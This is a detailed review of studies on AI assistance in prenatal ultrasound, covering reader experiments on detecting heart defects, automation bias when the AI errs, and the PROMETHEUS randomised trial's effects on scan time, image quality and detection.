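2. The image with the AI's label, "normal" or "AVSD".
3. The image with the label and a percentage for how likely AVSD was.
4. The image with the label, the percentage and a heatmap.

Each clinician made 2,000 judgements, for a total of 20,000. The images came in random order, so practice probably doesn't explain the differences between the conditions, though it could in the gestational age experiment by Nicolson and colleagues. But every clinician saw each image four times. If clinicians remembered the AI's label from an earlier showing, they were not really working alone in the first condition, and the AI's effects would look smaller than they were.

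| Accuracy | All ten clinicians | Consultants and sonographers | Trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.777 |
| With label | 0.865 | 0.888 | 0.810 |
| With label and percentage | 0.850 | 0.872 | 0.797 |
| With label, percentage and heatmap | 0.858 | 0.877 | 0.814 |

The AI's advice improved clinicians' accuracy even though the AI alone was less accurate (0.798) than they were. This was possible because the AI recognised more of the AVSD images (86.8%, against 82.7% for unaided clinicians), although it also called more normal hearts abnormal (27.2%, against 13.9%). With the label, clinicians on average recognised 86.6% of the AVSD images, almost as many as the AI, while their rate of false alarms hardly changed (13.6%).

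The gain was still only about two more correct answers per 100 images. It was larger for trainees than for the more experienced clinicians, and it was not statistically significant when the two consultants were analysed separately. Day and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the group as a whole, but their method treats the 5,000 judgements in each condition as independent. The judgements came from ten people looking at images of 36 fetuses, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

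### When the AI was wrong

The AI was right on 399 of the 500 images and wrong on 101. Splitting the results into these two groups reveals a drawback that is not visible in the overall averages.

| Accuracy of all ten clinicians | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.865 | 0.761 |
| With label | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| With label and percentage | 0.901 | 0.649 |
| With label, percentage and heatmap | 0.907 | 0.644 (probably 0.664) |

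The images that the AI got wrong were also harder for clinicians, who were right on only 76.1% of them when unaided. The effect of bad advice is therefore the fall in accuracy from 76.1% to 69.3%, not the much wider gap between 90.8% and 69.3%. Showing the AI's label led to roughly 170 more correct judgements where the AI was right and 70 fewer where it was wrong.

The article prints 0.644 for the heatmap condition, but this looks like a misprint for 0.664. The confidence interval, 0.634 to 0.693, centres on 0.664, and only the higher figure fits the overall accuracy of 0.858. If so, adding the heatmap to the percentage did not reduce accuracy further. Clinicians who saw both the percentage and the heatmap were still less accurate on these images than clinicians who saw only the wrong label (p = 0.046).

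Much of the harm came from defects that the AI missed. On AVSD images that the AI had wrongly labelled normal, clinicians working alone recognised the defect 72.1% of the time. The rate fell to 65.2% with the AI's label, 58.8% with the percentage and 57.9% with the heatmap. These rates are based on only about 33 images from at most 16 fetuses.

### Why more information might make errors more persuasive

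Day and colleagues had expected the extra information to help clinicians recognise bad advice. They suggest that it may instead have made the AI's decision seem more credible, particularly on difficult images where clinicians were already inclined to rely on the AI. This is an interpretation, because they did not ask the clinicians why they followed or rejected each output.

Another possible explanation is distraction, since a busier screen might make people less careful whether the AI is right or wrong. If so, accuracy should also have fallen on the images that the AI got right. It barely changed on them, from 0.908 to 0.901 with the percentage and 0.907 with the heatmap. This favours persuasion as the explanation, although those images were easier, so distraction may have done less harm on them.

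The heatmaps had a particular weakness with AVSD, which affects the crux, the point at the centre of the heart where the walls and valves meet. A model should use that area whether the heart is normal or not. For some wrong outputs, the heatmap highlighted an area outside the heart, which gave the clinician a reason to overrule the AI. For many others it highlighted the crux, which a clinician could easily take as a sign that the AI had assessed the heart properly. The heatmap showed which part of the image the AI had used, but not whether it had interpreted that part correctly.

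As for the percentages, neural networks tend to give scores that are too extreme. Day and colleagues tried to correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a constant, T, before converting it to a probability. For a choice between two answers, the calculation is:

probability of AVSD = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−raw score ÷ T))

A raw score of 4 gives a probability of 98% when T is 1 and 88% when T is 2. The lower figure may be closer to the actual accuracy on average. But the correction shrinks every score by the same rule and never changes their order, so an incorrect output that ranked above most of the correct ones still does. Nor can a clinician use it to decide which of two outputs with the same score to doubt. Day and colleagues suggest that a broad warning, such as advice to treat the output with caution, might work better than a precise number.

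### A trial of two output formats for preterm birth

A Danish trial (NCT07402668) compares a yes/no output with a percentage in a different obstetric task, predicting preterm birth. According to the copy of its registry entry on Syfrah (2026), the researchers aimed to recruit 125 doctors. The doctors read written cases with ultrasound images of the cervix, make their decisions and rate their confidence, then do so again after seeing the AI's output. The output, allocated at random, is either a label ("preterm" or "term") or an individual percentage risk. The doctors do not know that there are two versions.

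The main outcome is the Brier score, which measures how closely confidence matches correctness. The researchers convert each confidence rating to a scale from 0 to 1, subtract it from 1 if the decision was correct or from 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. A doctor whose confidence is 0.8 scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. The researchers average these scores over the cases, and a lower average is better.

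The score also improves with accuracy, which complicates the comparison. A doctor who is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but averages 0.21. Another who is 70% confident and always right averages 0.09, despite being badly underconfident. The secondary outcomes should help separate accuracy from calibration, because they include accuracy and the rates of helpful and harmful switches, meaning changes of decision after the AI output. Even a harmful switch may be bad luck, since a woman with a true risk of 30% will probably give birth at term.

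The entry gave a completion date of 1 June 2026, but an update that month still listed the trial as recruiting. The entry contains no results.

### How accurate the AI must be to help

Day and colleagues' split between correct and incorrect advice makes it possible to estimate how accurate an AI must be for its label to do more good than harm. The label raised clinicians' accuracy by 0.043 when it was right (0.908 − 0.865) and lowered it by 0.068 when it was wrong (0.761 − 0.693). If p is the share of images that the AI gets right, help and harm balance when:

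0.043 × p = 0.068 × (1 − p)

p = 0.068 ÷ (0.043 + 0.068) = 0.61

If the two effects stayed constant, an AI that was right on fewer than about 61% of images would make these clinicians worse on average. But the effects would probably change with the model's accuracy. The researchers told the clinicians how accurate the model was, and people who knew it was wrong on four images out of ten would presumably follow it less. Clinicians who rarely saw a more accurate model fail might become less watchful and do even worse when it was wrong.

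The threshold also depends on what the clinician sees. With the percentage added, the gain from correct advice was 0.036 and the loss from incorrect advice was 0.112, so the model had to be right about 76% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. Its accuracy was 79.8%, only just above that, so clinicians who saw the percentage did barely better than with no AI (0.850 against 0.844).

Nearly all fetuses have normal hearts, so for screening, the AI's effect on normal images should be calculated separately. On these images, the AI's label raised readers' accuracy by 0.029 when it was right and lowered it by 0.068 when it was wrong, so it improves accuracy overall only if it is right more than about 70% of the time. It was right on 72.8% of normal images and therefore helped only slightly. Almost all of the benefit came from the AVSD images, which made up half of the experiment but would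 be very rare in a clinic.

### From half the images to five in 10,000

Suppose that 10,000 women attend for an anomaly scan, five of the fetuses have AVSD, and the model examines one four-chamber image of each. If it performs as it did in the experiment:

- true flags = 5 × 0.868 = about 4
- false flags = 9,995 × 0.272 = about 2,700

In the experiment, the same rates produced 217 true flags and 68 false ones, so about three in four flags were right. In this screening example, only about one flag in 630 would be right. The model performs equally well in both cases, but screening includes far more normal hearts on which it can raise a false alarm.

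The level of trust in the tool that suited the experiment would be badly misplaced here. A flag would raise the chance of AVSD from one in 2,000 to about one in 630, which is a reason to look at the heart again but far from a diagnosis. Referring every flagged woman would send more than a quarter of all women scanned to a specialist. But a sonographer would scan about 2,300 women for every true flag and dismiss hundreds of false ones. She would have good reason to distrust the tool, and might then dismiss the true flag as well.

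About one in 11,000 unflagged fetuses would have an atrioventricular septal defect, but only one in 2,000 fetuses had one to begin with. A sonographer who checked unflagged hearts less carefully would be relying mostly on the rarity of the defect.

These figures illustrate the effect of prevalence and are not a forecast. The unaided clinicians' error rate was high enough to produce nearly 1,400 false alarms in the same 10,000 women, because the experiment made them choose between two answers from one frozen frame. In a clinic they could tilt the probe or watch the heart beat, and software that analyses whole clips may make fewer errors too. However, Day and colleagues expect their model to be less accurate in ordinary screening. Clinicians had diagnosed all of the study's AVSD cases before birth, so the defects that screening currently misses may be harder to see. The London group has since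 tested AI in a randomised trial with live scanning.

### Larger gains with commercial software

*Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software to Aid in the Identification of Ultrasound Findings* (Lam-Rachlin et al., 2025) reported much larger improvements with BrightHeart's software. Seven general obstetrician-gynaecologists and seven specialists in high-risk pregnancy reviewed 200 stored examinations from 18 to 24 weeks, with and without AI. They watched video clips of the heart rather than single frames and looked for eight findings that suggest a severe defect. A panel of fetal cardiologists had decided which findings were present.

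| Average across 14 readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal examinations identified | 78.2% | 93.5% |
| Normal examinations identified | 75.9% | 97.0% |
| Area under the curve | 0.825 | 0.974 |
| Reading time | 274 seconds | 226 seconds |
| Confidence score | 3.90 | 4.63 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal examination a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

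Half of the examinations were abnormal. Lam-Rachlin acknowledged to Healio, in *AI software improves ultrasound detection of congenital heart defects in pregnancy*, that this was not the rate in the real population, and called for a prospective test. Unaided readers found something suspicious in about a quarter of the normal examinations, and no screening service could send that many women to a cardiologist. The high rate of abnormal examinations may have made these readers quicker to suspect defects, in which case the AI had more false alarms to remove than it would in practice.

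The summary results also don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, and there may have been too few errors to analyse. *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Fetal Ultrasound Findings* (Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuracy figures that BrightHeart reports for the software alone, which imply only about four errors in 200 examinations. Readers could therefore have scored very well by accepting every output. Four people from BrightHeart co-wrote the conference version, *AI Significantly Improves Detection of Prenatal Ultrasounds Suspicious for Major Congenital Heart Defects* (Lam-Rachlin, Punn and colleagues, 2025).

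A newer study of a competing product, *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), does report how readers responded to the AI's mistakes. Thirteen American physicians read 750 still images with and without Sonio Suspect, at least 28 days apart. The software looks for eight abnormal findings, four in the chest and the rest in the brain and abdomen. With AI, the physicians identified 88.5% of the findings, up from 54.2%, and specificity rose from 80.7% to 87.9%. Staff of Sonio, which makes the software, co-wrote the study.

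The AI's answer differed from the expert reference in 12% of cases. Readers agreed with 70% of its misses and about 76% of its false alarms (the article gives slightly different figures for false alarms in different places). Not all of this agreement is automation bias, because unaided physicians missed almost half of the findings, and many would probably have missed the same ones without the AI. To measure the harm, Morisset and colleagues would have to compare each physician's aided and unaided answers on the images that the AI got wrong, as Day and colleagues did.

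Some of the improvement may also have come from knowing what to look for. The physicians did not know in advance which eight findings counted. When they worked without AI, they had to report any abnormality they noticed, and a finding they didn't mention counted as missed. With AI, the screen listed the relevant findings for each view. A checklist without AI might have produced part of the gain, but no group used one.

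### A Japanese study of a graphical explanation

An older experiment is sometimes a counterexample to the idea that explanations do harm. *Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening* (Sakai, Komatsu and colleagues, 2022) showed doctors a graph of how closely a heart scan followed the normal pattern.

The software works on a video in which the probe sweeps from the fetus's abdomen up through the heart. In each frame it looks for 18 structures, such as the valves, the chambers and the great vessels. A neural network then compresses the list of structures found in a short run of frames into two numbers, which become a point on a graph. As the sweep continues, the points trace a path. In a normal heart the path spreads widely, passing near one fixed point for the four-chamber view and another for the vessels above the heart.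 If the software can't find a normal structure where it should be, part of the path is missing and the area inside it shrinks. The abnormality score is based on that area:

abnormality score = 1 − (area of this path ÷ largest area in the test set)

The researchers trained the network only on normal hearts, so they did not need hundreds of examples of every rare defect. The shape is also meant to stay the same if the probe moves slowly or rescans the same area.

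Twenty-seven doctors from one Japanese university's hospitals judged 40 videos from 20 fetuses, half of which had CHD. They went through the videos unaided, then again with the graphs and scores.

| Area under the curve | Unaided | With graph and score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (8) | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| Fellows (10) | 0.829 | 0.890 |
| Residents (9) | 0.616 | 0.748 |

The AI alone scored 0.861. Residents, the least experienced group, improved the most but would have done better by following the AI's score. Sakai and colleagues conclude that doctors need experience to use such explanations. But the residents had little guidance, since nobody had told them how accurate the AI was and their training included only one pair of sample graphs. *Doctors use AI to analyze ultrasound video for fetal heart problems*, an account from RIKEN, the research institute behind the study, describes the test as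 taking place in a clinical setting, but the doctors watched stored videos on a laptop.

The unaided round always came first, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. More importantly, no group saw the abnormality score without the graph, so the experiment shows that doctors did better with both but can't show that the graph contributed anything.

### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to. Average performance improved with AI in all four experiments, including in Day and colleagues' conditions with a percentage or a heatmap, although the gain with the percentage was not statistically significant. Only Day and colleagues compared an explained output with a plain label, and only they measured how much wrong advice changed clinicians' accuracy. The other three experiments did not test, and so do not contradict, their finding that the extra information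 made the AI's errors more harmful.

The gap in accuracy between the AI and its readers probably explains much of the size of the gains. BrightHeart's software was far more accurate than the unaided readers, so almost any movement towards its output was an improvement. In London, the model was less accurate than the specialists using it. The same pattern appears within the experiments, where trainees and residents gained more than their senior colleagues.

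The type of information may also have mattered. BrightHeart's software names each finding and highlights the frames in which the reader can assess it, so a doctor who doubts a finding knows which part of the heart to examine and can see it moving. Day and colleagues' clinicians had a heatmap, a coloured patch on a single frame, with nothing further to check. This difference is a plausible reason to prefer named findings over heatmaps, but the experiments also differed in their software, images and readers, so they can't isolate the effect of the type of information.

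### How accurate detection models are now

*Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities* (D'Alberti, Patey and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies published up to February 2025. On average, the models flagged 89% of abnormal hearts and left 91% of normal ones unflagged. They flagged 85% of abnormal hearts when the task covered a variety of defects and 92% when it covered a specific one. These averages are probably too high, because the reviewers used the model with the highest specificity when a study reported several, and they rated the risk of bias as moderate to high. Most models outperformed less experienced clinicians, but the reviewers warn that the studies define expertise inconsistently.

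Two more recent conference abstracts report better figures for BrightHeart's software. Saphier and Saphier (2026), in *Retrospective Analysis of AI Alarm Rate in Prenatal Cardiac Screening*, ran it on examinations that one American physician had performed since 2014. Lam-Rachlin, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an AI Software for Major CHD Screening in a Prenatal Diagnostic Center*, cover seven months of scans during which sonographers could consult the software on a tablet.

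| Source | Examinations | Severe CHD flagged | Hearts without suspicious findings or abnormalities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelop and colleagues | 877, stored, many abnormal | 271 of 280 | 2.3% |
| Saphier and Saphier | 1,858, stored, one practice | 5 of 5 | 5.5% |
| Lam-Rachlin, Fox and colleagues | 1,253, consecutive, one centre | 4 of 4 | 3.3% |

In the practice studied by Saphier and Saphier, the software raised about 19 false alarms for every severe defect. That is far more manageable than 630 flags for each case of AVSD, partly because the software makes fewer errors on normal hearts and partly because severe defects together are more common than AVSD alone. Most flags in a screening clinic will still be false. The detection rates are also much less certain than they look, since detecting nine severe defects out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 66%.

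The software also didn't assess every heart. Saphier and Saphier began with 3,925 examinations, but only 1,858 contained the required two seconds of video for each of three heart views. Some of the older records may have held fewer clips. In other cases the fetus may have been lying awkwardly, which is when a sonographer would most want help.

*Prenatal detection of congenital heart defects* (2025), the protocol for the large international CAIFE study, says AI detection of congenital heart defects is not yet accurate enough for practical clinical use. That now seems too pessimistic for severe defects in scans with complete views, at least when a clinician reviews each AI flag. It is still fair for milder defects and incomplete scans, for which the newer results offer little evidence.

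## Randomised trials during live scanning

In the reader experiments, clinicians judged images that somebody else had captured. In a live trial, participants do the scanning themselves, so researchers can also measure how AI affects the scan, including how long it takes and which images are saved. Few studies have done this. Day, Matthew and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, searched for papers up to September 2023 on software that finds planes or takes measurements in fetal scans. They judged 33 relevant, only one of which had tested the software live with feedback to the sonographer.

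### A pilot with two sonographers

That trial was a London pilot by members of the same group. In *Exploring a new paradigm for the fetal anomaly ultrasound scan*, Matthew, Skelton and colleagues (2021) recruited 23 women whose routine anomaly scan had led to no referral. Two sonographers, both co-authors, scanned each woman, one by hand and one with AI, and swapped methods from woman to woman. The software saved 13 standard planes and took the measurements while the sonographer moved the probe. An on-screen "traffic light" for each plane turned green to show high confidence that the software had captured it.

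The AI-assisted scans took 14.3 minutes on average, 35% less than the 21.9 minutes for manual scans. However, the software saved a satisfactory image for only 73% of the required planes, compared with 98% in the manual scans. The pilot could not show whether sonographers missed more abnormalities with AI, because both sonographers knew that every woman had already had a normal scan.

### How PROMETHEUS changed the scan

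PROMETHEUS added affected fetuses, random allocation and sonographers from outside the research team. Day, Matthew and colleagues (2025) published the final paper in NEJM AI under the same title as the preprint. They come from the London group that ran the AVSD experiment, and several are founders and shareholders of Fraiya, a company set up to sell the tool.

The trial involved 58 sonographers who regularly performed anomaly scans in South East England. Two came on each study day, and an online randomiser assigned one to scan with AI and the other without it. Both scanned the same women, up to three in a day, usually including one whose fetus had congenital heart disease (CHD). Seventy-eight women had both scans, and 26 of the fetuses had CHD. The sonographers did not know which fetuses had CHD, or that the trial was about the heart.

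For the sonographer using AI, the work went like this:

1. She had 15 minutes of one-to-one training, with a written guide and a video.
2. She moved the probe without stopping to freeze the picture, save images or place calipers. A computer fixed to the ultrasound machine received the live video and labelled every frame as one of 13 standard planes or as background.
3. A tablet showed a progress bar for each plane, which filled as the computer saved images. It also showed the current estimate of four measurements on a scale of normal values.
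4. After the scan came the image review. The tablet offered one image per plane, which she could accept or replace with one of eight others.
5. She wrote the report and chose between routine care, a repeat scan and referral to a specialist.

Unlike in ordinary biometry, the software measured the head, abdomen or femur in every suitable frame, often tens or hundreds of times, and combined the results into a running estimate with a margin of error. A single bad frame therefore had little influence on the estimate.

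The AI did not flag disease, so deciding whether the fetus was normal remained entirely the sonographer's job. The AI could affect detection only indirectly, and the hope was that a sonographer with fewer interruptions would notice more.

Sonographers in the manual group saved one image of each plane. They also took each of the four measurements on three separate images and chose the best. Both groups had at most 30 minutes and left out several parts of a normal examination, such as checking the placenta and the amniotic fluid.

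Under the protocol in the preprint, the AI group was also told not to save extra images or take extra measurements. A sonographer who doubted the head measurement could not redo it with calipers, although she could in a clinic. PROMETHEUS therefore does not show how often sonographers would override automatic biometry, and the time saved excludes any time they would have spent checking.

### Detection of heart defects

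A scan counted as positive for CHD if the sonographer both reported at least one heart view as abnormal or not seen and referred the woman to a specialist. Asking for a repeat scan did not count.

| | With AI | By hand | Difference (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetuses with CHD detected (sensitivity) | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) | 3.8 points (−18.9 to 26.6) |
| Fetuses without CHD cleared (specificity) | 52 of 52 (100%) | 48 of 52 (92.3%) | 7.7 points (−0.6 to 16.0) |

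Sensitivity was nearly equal with and without AI, but the sonographers did not detect all the same defects. The preprint reports a p-value of 0.705 for the difference, which fits only one pattern of results: both sonographers detected the defect in 17 fetuses, only the sonographer with AI detected it in four, only the sonographer without AI detected it in three, and neither detected it in two. Seven of the 26 fetuses therefore had a defect that only one of the two sonographers detected. Some of this disagreement must be ordinary variation between sonographers and between scans, but no fetus had two manual scans, so there is no way to tell how much.

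In the preprint, Day and colleagues called the improvement in specificity significant (p = 0.046). This result depends on four false alarms, all in manual scans. An exact version of the same test, which is more suitable for so few cases, gives p = 0.125. The published article replaced the p-values with confidence intervals, widened to allow for two main outcomes, and the interval for the difference in specificity includes zero. The trial did not establish that AI reduces false alarms, though that is a reasonable hope.

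The main claim is that AI-assisted scans were "non-inferior", which means that they were not worse than manual scans by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 25 percentage points, so if manual scanning detects 77 of 100 heart defects, a method that detected 52 would be right at the limit. The trial's results rule out a loss of more than about 19 defects in every 100. Day and colleagues acknowledge that smaller differences could matter clinically and urge caution, but they conclude that AI saves time "without a reduction in diagnostic performance", although their results exclude only a very large reduction.

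The researchers had also hypothesised that AI would improve detection, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help improve fetal ultrasound scanning* (2022).

The tool in PROMETHEUS gave no diagnosis for a sonographer to accept wrongly, so it's hard to see why Day and colleagues describe their findings as reassuring about automation bias. In the AVSD experiment, wrong AI labels made clinicians less accurate, but nobody in PROMETHEUS saw a label of that kind. A sonographer might still have taken a full progress bar as a sign that she had examined the heart properly, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

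### Why news reports give different figures

Summaries of the article give two different sets of accuracy figures. EMJ's *AI-Enhanced Ultrasound Scans Improve Efficiency and Reduce Sonographer Stress* reports a sensitivity of 88.9% with AI and 81.5% without, which covers all structural abnormalities. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence (AI) assistance demonstrates potential in reducing cognitive load* gives a difference of 3.8 points, which matches the heart-only results. Both summaries match the article, whose abstract leads with the figures for all structural abnormalities even though its stated primary outcome is CHD.

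| Sensitivity | With AI | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| CHD only | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
| All structural abnormalities | 24 of 27 (88.9%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) |

The second count adds one fetus with an abnormality outside the heart to the affected group, but the number detected with AI rises by three. One of the three is the added fetus, which both sonographers identified. The other two were already in the CHD group. The first count included them as missed heart defects, and the second includes them as detected because the sonographer referred the woman for another reason.

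One of those two could be a fetus that had both CHD and a real second abnormality. No other fetus in the CHD group had a second abnormality, so at least one "detection" must have come from a referral for something else. This was most likely a suspected abnormality that turned out not to exist, since the AI-assisted sonographers reported three of these in fetuses with CHD. Such a referral may still help, because a specialist would probably find the heart defect, but the detection would be accidental. The heart-only figures are therefore the better guide to what sonographers recognised.

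### Time and mental effort

| Median time in minutes | With AI | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 11.4 | 19.7 |
| Report, including image review | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Both | 15.6 | 24.1 |

Scanning took 42% less time with AI. Reporting took about the same time in both groups, even though the AI group also had to review images, so the whole examination was 35% shorter. The 95% confidence interval for the average saving in scan time was 7.4 to 11.1 minutes, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

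Press coverage often described this as faster diagnosis. The headline of Free Malaysia Today's *UK trial shows AI twice as fast at spotting foetal problems* (2025) credits the AI with spotting problems, which it did not do in the trial, and the article presents the 42% as the time saved on measuring. King's College London's press release, *AI could help sonographers identify abnormalities in the womb more quickly* (2025), more carefully attributes the identification to sonographers. Even so, the trial measured how long sonographers took to finish the scan, not how long they took to notice a defect.

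Day and colleagues measured cognitive load, or how mentally demanding a task is, with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After each scan, the sonographer marked a point on a line for each of six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well she had performed. The six marks counted equally towards the total, and a higher total means a heavier load. The median was 35 with AI and 46.5 without it. The researchers compared this difference with published scores from other kinds of work, including air traffic control, in which a fall of about 11 points would take someone from the middle of the range to the lightest quarter. On a second scale, a single rating of mental effort from 1 to 9, the median was 5 with AI and 6 without it.

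These are self-reports from people who knew which method they were using and had volunteered for a trial of AI. Each sonographer used only one method, so none could compare the two. The manual group's extra measurements probably added to their load as well as their time. These factors are unlikely to explain all of such a large difference, but a sonographer who measured only once would probably have had a load closer to the AI group's.

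Sonographers in the AI group had a median of four years' experience, compared with six in the manual group, which would, if anything, have worked against the AI. Day and colleagues also describe no adjustment for repeated scans by the same sonographer, a problem also seen in the reader experiments. Their confidence intervals may therefore be too narrow, but the time saving is large enough that it would still be clear with wider intervals.

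### Worse images in the record

After the trial, fetal medicine experts judged the saved images without knowing which method had produced them. An image was "clinically acceptable" if it allowed a reasonable assessment of the relevant conditions in the English screening programme. In the preprint, the AI-assisted scans did worse on all 13 planes, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. The table shows ten of the 13 planes.

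| Clinically acceptable images | By hand | AI in the trial | AI with later quality software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Femur | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Abdomen | 91% | 75% | 81% |
| Brain, at the ventricles | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Four-chamber view of the heart | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Left outflow tract of the heart | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| Right outflow tract of the heart | 79% | 51% | 67% |
| Lips | 88% | probably 43% | 54% |
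| Kidneys | 81% | 51% | 57% |
| Spine from the side | 79% | 42% | 39% |
| Spine from the back or front | 55% | 15% | 57% |

The preprint prints 33% for the lips, but the confidence interval beside it (31% to 56%) fits 43%.

The weakness came largely from how the software chose which images to offer. It often had several hundred frames of a plane, too many for a person to look through. It sorted them into 20 groups of similar frames, took one from each group, and ranked these by sharpness, magnification, how well centred they were and how late in the scan they came. None of these steps checked whether the right anatomy was visible, so a sharp, well-centred picture of the lips could still have one nostril missing.

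Day and colleagues later trained software to judge image quality directly and ran it on the same recordings. It closed the gap with manual scans for several planes, which shows that the recordings already contained better images. Five planes remained significantly worse than in manual scans: the left outflow tract, the brain at the ventricles, the lips, the spine from the side and the kidneys. The comparison also somewhat favours the new software, because an experienced research sonographer chose the final images from the nine on offer, whereas the visiting sonographers had chosen them in the trial.

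The trial's sonographers made the final choice of each image. The results do not include how often they replaced the first image, which would help show whether they accepted poor ones too readily. For some planes they may have had no good image to choose, and the protocol did not allow them to save one by hand.

A poor saved image perhaps matters little for the decision made during the scan if the sonographer saw the anatomy clearly, and there was no visible drop in CHD detection. But a colleague giving a second opinion, or a hospital investigating a missed diagnosis, will have only the saved images. Manual scans also produced poor images, with a third of their four-chamber views unacceptable.

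### Suspicions outside the heart

The sonographers using AI suspected four abnormalities outside the heart that specialists later ruled out: two cases of talipes (clubfoot), one cleft lip and one unusually bright bowel. Sonographers scanning without AI raised no such false suspicions. A false suspicion can mean another appointment and days of worry for the woman.

The four-to-none split could plausibly be due to chance, but so could the split in false alarms about the heart, where all four came from manual scans. Anyone who credits the AI with preventing false alarms about the heart should also blame it for the other four. Across both kinds, each method produced four false suspicions.

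The AI could have contributed to some of them. The sonographers could base their decisions on the image review, where an awkward frame of the lips might suggest a cleft that was not visible in the live picture. That can't explain the two cases of talipes, because none of the 13 saved planes shows the feet. Alternatively, sonographers who never had to stop scanning may have looked at more of the fetus and so had more chances to suspect something. If so, they should also find more real abnormalities, but confirming that would take a much larger trial.

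### More consistent measurements

The automatic measurements were more repeatable than the manual ones. Day and colleagues also ran the software on the recorded video of the manual scan, which gave a second set of automatic measurements from a different sonographer's scan of the same fetus. The two sets agreed more closely than even a single sonographer's repeated caliper measurements did. This repeatability is probably the trial's clearest benefit apart from saving time, although they did not plan the analysis in advance.

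The AI and manual head circumferences differed by 4.9 mm on average, and no one knows which was more accurate. In the pilot, Matthew and colleagues treated a difference of 5.4 mm as equal to about three days' growth. That is small for a fetus in the middle of the normal range, but near the 5th centile, where English sonographers must refer, the choice of method could determine whether a fetus is referred. Day and colleagues note that software could subtract the difference, but a clinic would first have to measure it on its own machines.

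### From the research session to a clinic list

PROMETHEUS was closer to clinical practice than any reader experiment, but it was a research session at one hospital. The scans were additional to the women's care, and no clinical decision depended on the results. The sonographers scanned at most three women each and knew that an abnormality might be present, so they may have been more careful than they would be at the end of a full day.

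One in three fetuses had CHD, compared with about one in 100 in the general population. As in the AVSD experiment, specialists had already diagnosed every case, mostly after an earlier scan had raised suspicion. The most common diagnosis was a right aortic arch (eight of the 26 cases), in which the main artery from the heart bends to the right instead of the left, often without causing symptoms. Detection rates in this group can't be compared directly with national figures for infants who need surgery.

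The fetuses were also older, at an average of about 25 weeks, roughly five weeks past the usual anomaly scan. Their hearts were therefore larger, which probably made defects easier to see with either method. The age difference may have put the software at a disadvantage, because Day and colleagues had trained it on scans taken at an average of 20 weeks with an older model of ultrasound machine. This mismatch may explain some of the poor images, in which case a routine clinic might get better ones.

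The time saving is the result most likely to shrink. It came mainly from periods when the screen would have been frozen, and the manual group had to freeze the screen for at least 12 measurements. Day and colleagues themselves say that sonographers in many cases measure just once. The pilot contains a useful check on this:

| Manual scans | Number | Total time | Time with screen frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
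| Pilot, measuring three times | 14 | 20.1 minutes | 7.8 minutes (39%) |
| Routine scans at one hospital | 782 | 19.6 minutes | 3.8 minutes (19%) |

If AI removes only the frozen time, a routine clinic would save closer to four minutes per scan than nine. This is a rough estimate, since the sonographers in the routine scans followed a fuller protocol and AI may save time in other ways. Matthew and colleagues still consider a saving of that size clinically useful. The saving could also be larger, because training was short and people who had used the tool for months might be faster. However, they might also stop checking the image review closely.

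AI does not always make scanning faster. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit*, a non-obstetric study of trainees learning to find a view of the upper right abdomen, novices took a median of 85 seconds with AI and 53 without. More experienced trainees took 44 seconds with AI and 28 without, and image quality did not improve in either group. One likely reason for the contrast with PROMETHEUS is that these trainees had to attend to an extra source of information while looking for the view, whereas the PROMETHEUS tool removed whole tasks.

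### What happens to the saved time

King's College London suggests that sonographers could use the time saved to talk to parents or look longer at areas of concern. Day and colleagues add that shorter scans may lower costs, which in practice would mean more appointments or fewer staff hours. These uses compete for the same time. A clinic that scans 12 women a day and saves four minutes on each gains 48 minutes, which it could use either to scan two more women or to give each of the 12 four more minutes.

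PROMETHEUS did not test any of these uses. The sonographers had up to 30 minutes and mostly finished well before that, so on the whole they did not use the spare time for more scanning. They had little reason to, because they were completing a research protocol and had no relationship with the woman. In the pilot, though, AI-assisted scans lasted 14.3 minutes, about two minutes more than the unfrozen part of the manual scans. The sonographers may have used those two minutes to examine the fetus, or they may have been waiting for the traffic lights to turn green.

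In a busy hospital, the manager who sets appointment lengths will probably have more say than the sonographer in how the saved time is used. If the manager shortens appointments by the full nine minutes but AI saves only four, sonographers would be more rushed with AI than without it, and they would lose the benefit of lower cognitive load first.

### Adding a second reader

Another use for the time is a second opinion. *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence* (Day, Venturini and colleagues, 2025) reused the PROMETHEUS recordings of 48 fetuses, half of them with CHD. The software extracted short video clips around the best frames of each heart view. Five fetal heart specialists reviewed the clips and, separately, the still images that sonographers had saved by hand.

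| | CHD detected | Normal hearts cleared | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual scan alone | 79.2% | 91.7% | – |
| Manual scan plus review of still images | 89.2% | 83.3% | 1 minute |
| Manual scan plus review of AI clips | 97.5% | 76.7% | 3.75 minutes |

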